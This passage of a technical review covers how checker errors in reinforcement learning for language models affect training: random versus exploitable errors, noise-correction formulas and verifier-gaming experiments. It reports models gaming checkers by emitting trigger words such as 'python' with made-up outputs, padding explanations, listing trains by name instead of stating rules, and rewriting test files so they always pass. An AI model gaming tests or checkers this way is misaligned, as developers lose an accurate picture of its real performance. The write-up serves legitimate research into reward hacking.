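Flipping 10% of the verdicts individually also gives J = 0.8, but it increases the standard deviation on hard and easy problems. On the problem with 90% wrong answers, with rewards of 0 or 1, individual flips reduce the gap from 3.33 to 2.08, while whole-group flips reduce it only to 2.67. The difference is clearest in groups without a correct answer. Flipping such a group as a whole does no harm, because every answer gets a reward of 1 and every advantage stays at zero. With groups of 16, flipping 10% of verdicts individually would reward at least one wrong answer in about 81% of these groups, and training would reinforce it.

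A checker that reverses every verdict on a problem would be unusual. It is more likely to reject all the correct answers in a group or accept all the wrong ones. The study also tested these two errors, with a separate random draw for each. If only one occurs, every answer gets the same reward and the group provides no learning signal. If both occur, the advantages reverse. With both error rates at 10%, 81% of groups keep their signal, 18% lose it and 1% have it reversed. The average is again 80% of the clean signal, but reversals are much rarer than with the simple flip.

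Either error on its own has the same effect on the advantages, so swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates makes no difference in this version. The experiment therefore can't show which error is worse, and it doesn't conflict with Rad and colleagues' result.

The study also trained Qwen3 8B with model judges, which predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, fairly close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller judge had lower precision. The reward from the smaller judge kept rising while the true score fell, which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit systematic errors. The study included only one run per judge, and the precision figures are not directly comparable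 because each judge was measured on its own policy's answers.

### Training with 40% of the rewards reversed

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and reversed the rewards for all answers to a randomly chosen share of the problems. When they reversed the rewards on 40% of the problems (J = 0.2), the model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under clean training. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 50%.

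Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a critic's forecast instead of a group mean, so the cancellation that makes whole-group flips mild in GRPO can't explain this result. If all the answers to a question are wrong and their rewards are flipped to 1, GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. In PPO, those rewards usually exceed the critic's forecast, so all of the wrong answers are reinforced.

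A better explanation is that the model needed very little information about correctness to do well on this benchmark. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases that are common in good solutions, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. The score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the responses grew so long that they hit the length limit. Most of the rise from 5% must therefore have come from changes in how the model wrote and reasoned, which a very inaccurate checker can still encourage. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to solve these problems before reinforcement learning began.

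This also helps explain why the results of the code experiment look so much worse. At J = 0.2, Lv and colleagues' model made about 95% of the improvement it made with clean training, whereas at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model made only 23% to 40%. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in task, model, algorithm and type of flip. But a benchmark on which a model can improve by 65 points without any answer checking is relatively insensitive to checker errors.

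Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers to slow training without much effect on the final result. The MBPP experiments suggest otherwise for GRPO, since individual flips gave lower scores than whole-group flips.

They also varied the accuracy of a reward model on open-ended questions, where the errors come from a trained network and aren't random, and used GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net win rate only 4 points higher than the policy trained with a 75%-accurate one, but a 65%-accurate reward model produced a much weaker policy.

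### Training length, penalties and model family

In theory, every checker with a positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, but none of the experiments ran long enough to confirm this. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps and say they can't be sure where the curves would end. Lv and colleagues show the first 150 steps, by the end of which the scores had levelled off, with the noisier runs slightly lower.

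*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also reports a more detailed measurement, which fits the idea that random errors mainly slow learning. With 40% of groups flipped, the share of problems solved in one attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for clean training. The share solved at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4% in both cases. The policy trained with errors could therefore solve as many problems, but less reliably.

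The prediction of equal final accuracy also assumes that nothing holds the policy back. Many training set-ups include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the original model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that with a fixed penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. If $p$ is the final chance of a correct answer, $p_0$ the original model's chance and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, then

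$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{J}{\beta s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the end of training. Errors reduce $J/s$, so they reduce the distance that the policy can move.

The proof doesn't give the size of the loss, which can be negligible when the penalty is weak. Since $s$ is never more than 0.5, a checker with J = 0.8 and a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$ would raise the log-odds by at least 40, enough to bring almost any starting policy to practically 100% accuracy. The formula assumes that each iteration finds the best possible policy under the penalty, which real training does not do. Rad and colleagues' equations also give a final accuracy below 100% when there is a penalty. When J is negative, the penalty prevents a total collapse, but the policy still ends up worse than it began. The code and MBPP experiments used no penalty.

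Rad and colleagues show that clipping, the cap on how much one batch can change the policy, has almost no effect on the expected speed or direction of learning when the steps are small. With larger steps, the updates from flipped and unflipped groups are no longer equal and opposite, so the $(1-2e)$ rule for whole-group flips is only approximate. A weaker gradient also doesn't always slow learning. The MBPP runs used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its step size to the size of recent gradients, so a 20% weaker signal need not produce 20% smaller steps.

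It is also unclear how much the results depend on the model. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B tolerated reversed rewards about as well as the 7-billion-parameter version, while Llama-3.1-8B tolerated them poorly and learned less even from clean rewards. They conclude that only models with strong reasoning ability are robust to errors.

Other results don't fit that pattern, so a developer can't assume that a Qwen model will tolerate checker errors or that a Llama model won't. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports experiments on the MATH dataset with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives. Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.56% with these errors, almost the same as its 52.76% with clean rewards, while Qwen3-4B dropped from 52.24% to 24.87%. In the MBPP study, Llama 3.1 8B's best scores with flipped groups ranged from 0.643 to 0.678, compared with 0.658 from clean training, although its performance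 later declined even without errors.

### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows the checker's error rates, a simple formula can remove the average effect of random errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{J}$$

Suppose the false-positive rate $f$ is 20% and the false-negative rate is 10%, so that J = 0.7. An accepted answer then gets 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29. The checker accepts 90% of the correct answers, which therefore average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. It accepts 20% of the wrong answers, which average 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. A perfect checker would give the same averages.

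Standard GRPO cancels this correction. It subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so first subtracting one number from every reward and dividing by another doesn't change the advantages. The method therefore also replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been without errors. To get this estimate, it calculates the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that random errors are expected to add. Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, needs only the first correction.

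To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems, altered the correct answers to half of them, and counted the checker's mistakes. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they set aside about 1,494 examples. According to their bound, the estimate of J would be within about 18% to 24% of the true value for the two reward models they used in mathematics.

The table shows the accuracy of small models trained with Dr. GRPO. The GSM8K results with artificial errors come first, followed by results with real reward models on GSM8K and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

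| Policy | Source of errors | False positives | False negatives | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips | 10% | 20% | 69.40% | 71.17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips | 40% | 50% | 48.38% | 56.34% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random flips | 10% | 20% | 59.84% | 71.04% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.90% | 73.20% |
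| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B, on APPS | 53% | 23.3% | 9.01% | 10.50% |

The correction improved accuracy in every row, by up to 6.7 points with a real reward model. The improvement may not come from removing the checker's errors, though. With Dr. GRPO and a single pair of error rates for the whole dataset, the correction just divides every advantage by J. This has the same effect as increasing the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty, by a factor of about 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. A developer might get the same benefit by reducing the penalty.

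One result in the table supports this reading. The Llama model reached 71.04% with the correction, well above the 65.69% it reached with clean rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which helps the model generalize. But a correction that only restored the clean signal shouldn't beat clean training by five points, so the original settings may have given the reward too little weight.

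The results with standard GRPO raise a different doubt. As a comparison, the researchers applied the reward formula without adjusting the standard deviation, which should make no difference. Yet with one reward model, accuracy fell from 76.47% to 72.82%, probably because of random variation between runs. The full correction reached 79.12%, a gain of 2.7 points over the uncorrected run, which is smaller than that 3.7-point drop.

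Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. Their "backward" correction converts the observed rewards into an unbiased estimate of the clean learning signal, which requires both the false-positive and false-negative rates. Their "forward" correction reweights the terms in the gradient so that the expected update points in the same direction as with clean rewards. It requires only the false-negative rate.

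A simple set of weights shows how one rate can be enough. Give each accepted answer a weight of $n$, the false-negative rate, and each rejected answer a weight of $-(1-n)$. The average weight of a correct answer is

$$(1-n)\,n - n(1-n) = 0$$

and that of a wrong answer is

$$fn - (1-f)(1-n) = -J$$

As long as J is positive, training with these weights pushes wrong answers down and leaves correct ones alone on average. The false-positive rate affects only the strength of the push. These weights are the ordinary rewards minus a constant, $1-n$, which reflects that random errors don't change the expected direction of training even without this subtraction.

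Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rules rejected. They report that both corrections did better than uncorrected training on mathematics problems, and that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable at higher error rates.

Neither kind of correction can identify which verdicts were wrong. As long as J is positive, the formula in *Noise-corrected GRPO* still gives accepted answers a higher reward than rejected ones. A correct answer that the checker rejected therefore still gets a negative advantage whenever the checker accepted another answer in its group. As J approaches zero, small errors in the estimated rates also change the formula's result a great deal. And if the reference answers are wrong, error rates measured against them will be wrong too.

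## Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Many real checker errors follow a pattern, and training can teach the policy to produce that pattern. A checker that makes very few mistakes at the start of a run can then end up rewarding almost everything. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers at random, no way of writing a wrong answer will raise its chance of a reward above 20%.

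### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of checker error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on some property of the problem or the answer, such as its format, its language or whether it contains a particular word.

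A policy can learn to avoid a systematic false negative by writing its answers differently, and it can learn to trigger a systematic false positive. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the checker. For example, a judge that accepts every answer written in Latin makes a systematic error, but a policy that never writes in Latin will never earn a reward from it.

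A checker's false-positive rate can change during training even if the checker stays the same, because the rate is an average over the wrong answers that the policy currently writes. Suppose a checker's only fault is that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and 5% of the policy's wrong answers contain it at first. The false-positive rate is then 5% and J is 0.95. If the policy learns to put the phrase in every answer, the false-positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to zero.

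### One error at a time

Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of three to six numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could track the true reward of every rollout alongside the training reward. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four rollouts each. At this difficulty, the models answered about 20% of problems correctly at the start and reached about 90% when trained with an accurate checker.

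They then added errors to the checker and sorted the results into four outcomes. In the ideal outcome, the checker makes practically no errors. In a delay, the true reward stays below that of clean training for a while but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, the true reward rises but levels off below that of clean training. In a collapse, it eventually falls. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that the trained models solved in one attempt.

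| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
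| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The LaTeX error did almost no lasting harm because the policies stopped using the marker. Random errors did more harm. With 50% false negatives, OLMo was still 13.5 points below clean training at the end of the run, so calling the effect a "delay" understates it.

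With the 10% tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Most groups then had identical rewards, so learning stalled. Some of the improvement before then may not have come from better arithmetic. The untrained Qwen model solved 20.6% of the problems at the sampling temperature used in training, but 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes its word choice less random.

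The pattern held in repeat runs with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with the larger OLMo3-32B, but it depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But accepting nearly correct answers made its performance collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses did little to make its answers more accurate.

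### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

Both trigger words guaranteed a reward, and a policy could in principle have added either one to an otherwise normal solution. The models did roughly that with "Certainly", opening with "Certainly!" and then doing mostly correct arithmetic.

With "python", training reinforced the behaviour that usually goes with the word, and that behaviour replaced the arithmetic. The models wrote a short Python program for the sum, followed by a block that was supposed to show its output. But they couldn't run code, so they made up the number. For the sum above, they answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

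Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. They calculate each answer's advantage from the true rewards, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the trigger and $A_i^*$ is the advantage answer $i$ would have with a perfect checker. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group.

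In the group of eight from the first section, the three correct answers have a true advantage of +1.29 and the five wrong ones have −0.77. If four wrong answers contain the trigger, its conditional advantage is −0.77. If all three correct answers and one wrong answer contain it, the conditional advantage is

$$\frac{3 \times 1.29 - 0.77}{4} \approx +0.77$$

The faulty checker reinforces the trigger in both cases. In the first, it accepts seven answers, and the four wrong ones with the trigger get the same advantage (+0.38) as the three correct ones. As the policy answers in the triggering style more often, it solves the problem less often. In the second case, the checker accepts four answers, each with an advantage of +1.00, and three of them are correct, so reinforcing the trigger mostly reinforces good solutions as well.

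### Predicting the outcome from the trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested whether conditional advantage predicts the outcome by repeating the OLMo experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. They sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained model and found 149 suitable phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained one model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one. The table gives four examples.

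| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase when adding a number |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in the first step |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the problem without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |

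Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau even when fairly rare, because the policy learned them along with correct solutions. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common. Rare ones tended to disappear as the policy learned to solve the problems, and did little harm.

In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two numbers. The four examples don't fit a simple product, since "let me verify" and "reason step by" have small products of −0.008 and −0.017 but very different outcomes. There seems to be a threshold between them. The experiment provides no evidence about phrases that appear in fewer than 5% of answers.

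The trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word at all. J helps to explain this. Among answers that contain the trigger, the checker accepts all the correct ones and a share $p$ of the wrong ones, so J is $1-p$. J is zero when the trigger always works, but 0.2 at 80% and 0.5 at 50%, so correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. For the judge described earlier that accepted about 90% of empty openings, J was only about 0.1, and that run collapsed.

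Some errors are harder to trigger. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. Ranges around 300 tokens did more harm, probably because answers converged to that length in clean training.

### A smaller tolerance that does more harm

Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near misses only above the correct answer or only below it, rather than on both sides. This checker rewarded fewer wrong answers than the original and had a lower initial false-positive rate, but the models did worse with it, especially OLMo, whose performance collapsed.

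This is probably because a one-sided tolerance changes the answer the policy should aim for. If the correct answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that makes small mistakes is safest aiming at 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, because the policy can then be off by 5 in either direction. Training with the one-sided checker therefore pushes the policy away from the correct answer. A developer who compared the two checkers by error rate would still choose the one-sided checker, the more harmful of the two, because it accepts fewer wrong answers.

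### A checker that rejects English

A policy may be able to avoid even an extreme systematic false negative. In another experiment, the checker gave no reward to any answer that a language-detection program classified as English. Almost all correct answers were in English at first, so the false-negative rate started near 100%.

Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the detector by inserting repeated English words. Once the models could get past the language rule, they began to improve at arithmetic, so Egashira and colleagues classify the result as a delay. But the true reward in this experiment measures only whether the sum is correct. A developer who wanted readable answers in English would not consider either model successfully trained.

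The policy can't learn to avoid every false negative. If a checker rejects all answers to problems from one field, no change in wording will earn a reward, and training on those problems does nothing useful.

Two errors can also interact. When the checker both rejected English and accepted "Certainly" in other languages, Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the trigger. Its training was only delayed, while OLMo, which had kept writing English words, collapsed.

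### Taking turns with a trusted checker

A developer may have an accurate checker that costs too much to use at every training step. Egashira and colleagues tried using one at regular intervals and the faulty one for the remaining steps. For errors that caused a plateau, using the accurate checker once every ten steps was enough to prevent most of the loss in performance, though the model took longer to improve. With the "python" error, training still collapsed at that frequency, only a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using the accurate checker every second step.

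The policies mostly kept the trigger even when this worked. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker went on accepting everything. The policy therefore learned only from the training steps that used the trusted checker. If the developer later stopped using that checker, nothing would push the policy towards correct answers.

### Beyond injected errors and arithmetic

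Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a weakness built into the checker. In their tasks, the model reads descriptions of several trains and must give a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer labels each train correctly, so the model can list the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule.

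In one experiment, two copies of a model differed only in the checker used to train them. The stricter checker also renamed the trains and tested the same answer again, so an answer that just listed trains by name failed, while a real rule still passed. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the training reward and the stricter reward appeared midway through the run and kept growing. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

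An experiment on open-ended tasks supports the idea that the link between a trigger and good answers matters. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a bonus for features such as self-praise or particular words, in addition to a model judge's usual score. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. The researchers think the other two features were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

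An odds ratio measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, where 1 means no association. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for the feature with an odds ratio of 1.09, at step 301 for 0.86 and at step 478 for 0.53. The order was the same on medical questions. Self-praise, which took longest to appear in the instruction-following runs, also did the most damage. The model trained with it scored 23.7 on a related benchmark, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus. Six runs are little evidence, but the result resembles the one for phrases, where triggers associated with good answers spread more easily and triggers associated with bad answers did more harm once they spread.

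Egashira and colleagues conclude that the effects of checker errors are hard to predict. Conditional advantage helps only if a developer already knows the trigger and has true rewards for a sample of answers. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues are more hopeful in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). They trained models to explain access-control decisions, where a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. Before training, they measured how often each faulty checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it overrated explanations on average. Checkers that did both led the models to pad their explanations with irrelevant reasons.

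These measurements predicted the type of outcome but not the amount of damage. With one faulty checker, true reward was 0.218 lower than with exact checking in the original set-up, but only 0.017 to 0.096 lower in ten runs on different software.

### Does training amplify errors or inherit them?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes a model exploit checker errors more or only preserves a tendency the model already had. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that training increases exploitation. Models received an arithmetic puzzle and a file containing its test, and could either solve the puzzle or cheat, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly.

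The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them. The models still almost never cheated after fine-tuning. But during reinforcement learning, the cheating rate peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

By contrast, Zhang found that an ordinary set of unit tests, because of its errors, already rewarded wrong programs at the start of training, and that their share did not grow.

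A standard result supports inheritance. If training finds the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the new probability of an answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$ is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The correct answer and an accepted wrong answer have the same reward, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 5% of the time and rejected answers otherwise. If training removes all the rejected answers, the first two end up at 89% and 11%. The ratio is still 8 to 1, although the policy now gives the wrong answer more than twice as often.

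Real training takes many small steps and often has no KL penalty, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong can change. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this share grows whenever the sum of two effects is positive. The first effect raises the share, and gets stronger as the share grows. The second is a side effect of learning correct answers, and can raise or lower the share.

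### How problems affect one another

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) argues that training can amplify or suppress errors because the same network answers every problem. An update that makes an answer more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others. If the checker accepts the wrong answer "97" on many problems, these updates reinforce one another. If it accepts "97" on one problem and rejects it on the rest, the rejections make "97" less likely on every problem, including the one where it is accepted.

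A simplified calculation gives the balance between the two. Assume that the policy gives the wrong answer equally often on every problem and that each problem's update affects all the others equally. Let $V$ be the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and $u$ the share of problems on which it accepts this wrong answer. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is $1-V$ where the checker accepts it and $-V$ where the checker rejects it. The average push is

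$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

If the checker accepts the wrong answer on 60% of problems and the policy's pass rate is 50%, the push is +0.1. When the pass rate reaches 90%, the push is −0.3. The same error can therefore grow early in training and shrink later. Li and colleagues' full formula weights each problem by how often the policy gives the wrong answer and how strongly the problems affect one another. It covers only part of the effect, since they found that the influences between problems it leaves out were about as large.

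They tested the idea on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with a small network of about 102,000 parameters. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the exact probability of each one at every step. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer on every problem, which kept the false-positive rate at 1 in 99. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64.

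The original model gave the correct answer 44.1% of the time. On average, 12.8% of its answers that the checker accepted were wrong, partly because the researchers had included these wrong answers in its earlier training. The table shows how much reinforcement learning changed this share, in percentage points averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one wrong answer |
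|---|---|---|
| Adam, chosen learning rate | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, next higher learning rate | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |
| Plain gradient descent | −7.7 | +86.7 |

Errors on single problems became rarer, while the shared error grew in most settings. With plain gradient descent, the model with the shared error ended up giving the wrong answer almost every time. The +2.8 in the first row is not a reliable increase, since its standard error is 5.0 points and most of the ten runs finished at or below about 14%. At the highest learning rates, even the single-problem errors grew. The more dependable finding is that shared errors grew more, or shrank less, than single-problem errors at every learning rate at which training was stable.

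To confirm that the shared network was responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems that shared an error then made almost no difference. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the separate copies reduced the share of wrong answers by 9.0 points and reached 95.9% accuracy.

The outcome also depends on where the original model already tends to give the wrong answer. In another test, Li and colleagues trained the model to give the same wrong answer on every problem, then varied only which problems the checker accepted it on. The shared network suppressed the answer more than independent parameters did, even when the checker accepted it on half the problems. In the main experiment, the model had learned each wrong answer mostly on the problems where the checker accepted it, so there was less of it for rejections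 on other problems to suppress.

A KL penalty kept the model closer to its original mix of answers, which prevented amplification but also prevented the helpful suppression. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the studies may conflict because only some of the errors work the same way on every task. The faults in Zhang's unit tests differ from task to task, whereas rewriting the test file in *Countdown-Code* works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues have not measured this effect in either study, and Zhang's errors stayed level instead of shrinking. Models also don't always learn to exploit an error that works on every task. Six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models never discovered the *Countdown-Code* cheat without examples, and OLMo stopped using "let me verify" even though it would have earned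 a reward on every sum.

The multiplication experiment suggests that counting a checker's mistakes is a poor way to choose which ones to repair. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 problems, one shared by all the problems and one specific to each. They compared removing the shared error with removing all the separate ones. Either repair eliminates 64 mistakes, so an audit based on the count would rate them equally. After training at the chosen learning rate, the model reached 98.7% accuracy with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At the next higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points. The training reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching only that number would not have noticed which repair had failed.

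## Rules, judges and hybrids trained side by side

Several studies have trained the same model with different checkers and compared the results. A model judge helps most when the rules reject many correct answers, but a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, an updated version of *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. Their policy averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks after training with rules alone and 57.3 with a hybrid checker, in which a model judge rechecks the answers that the rules reject. When they fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate, the average dropped to 55.6, and the policy learned to exploit the judge.

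### Accuracy before training

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two language-model answers to each. GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 answers as correct or wrong. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels, some of them for science questions, and agreed with GPT-4o almost every time (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

The table shows the share of correct answers that three rule checkers accepted. The answers come from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

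| Rule checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

About 99% or more of the answers that each checker accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected some correct answers, such as 45° when the reference answer was π/4. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of correct answers were accepted on average, is for VERL's checker, which mostly compares strings. The training experiments used Math-Verify, which rejected only half as many correct answers.

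Math-Verify accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues think this is because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match. False negatives could therefore become more common as a policy improves. But this comparison used separate, finished models, and a policy in training can also learn to write answers in forms that the rules accept, as Xu and colleagues' policies may have done in the TinyV experiments.

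### How a hybrid combines its two checkers

The hybrid has the same design as Xu and colleagues' combination of Prime Verifier and TinyV. Let $f_r$ and $n_r$ be the rules' false-positive and false-negative rates, and let $f_j$ and $n_j$ be the judge's rates on the answers that the rules reject. The hybrid rejects a correct answer only if both checkers reject it, and it accepts a wrong answer if either one accepts it:

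$$n = n_r\, n_j, \qquad f = f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_j$$

On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify rejected 6.5% of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues first tried adding a judge that was not specifically trained to judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. It accepted half of these rejected answers, so the hybrid of rules and judge had a false-negative rate of about 3.2%. Used alone, the judge rejected 23% of the correct answers, which Huang and colleagues attribute to small models overthinking simple cases.

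The judge raises J only if the correct answers it recovers outweigh the wrong ones it lets in. Since $f_r$ is close to zero, the condition is roughly

$$f_j < n_r\,(1 - n_j)$$

On DeepScaleR, the hybrid has a lower J than the rules alone if the judge accepts more than about 3% (0.065 × 0.5) of the wrong answers passed to it. The limit is much higher on WebInstruct-Verified, a general-science training set, because Math-Verify rejects 53% of the correct answers there. A judge that recovered half of them could accept up to 27% of the wrong answers before J fell below that of the rules.

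The rules also don't protect against a policy that writes nonsense. They reject the nonsense, but the hybrid then sends it to the judge, which makes the final decision.

### Training with each checker

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR using GRPO, with 1,024 problems per step, groups of eight and no KL penalty. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems to estimate the true reward. The table compares the checkers. Its two middle columns describe the judge's verdicts on answers that Math-Verify rejected, averaged over the four mathematics sets. The untrained policy scored 41.0.

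| Checker | Correct answers recovered | Precision of the judge | Score after training | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | | | 55.0 | No |
| With the DeepSeek judge | 49% | 68% | 57.3 | No |
| With the DeepSeek judge, fine-tuned | 62% | 73% | 55.6 | Yes, from about step 450 |
| With General-Verifier | 86% | 90% | 57.0 | No |

The first hybrid increased training time by 25.7%. Its lead over the rules did not shrink with further training, so training longer with the rules would not have closed the gap. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, AIME 2024 (from 15.3 to 20.4) and Minerva Math (from 37.5 to 41.2). Scores on GSM8K and OlympiadBench rose by half a point or less.

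Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so the 2.3-point gap could be partly luck. But the hybrid with General-Verifier also beat the rules on two other training sets. After training on Skywork-OR1, the average on the six benchmarks was 60.6 with the hybrid and 58.7 with the rules. After training on WebInstruct-Verified, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 45.0 with the hybrid and 41.4 with the rules. This was the largest of the three gains, and WebInstruct-Verified is the training set where the rules reject the most correct answers. However, GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the difference is about seven answers.

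### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

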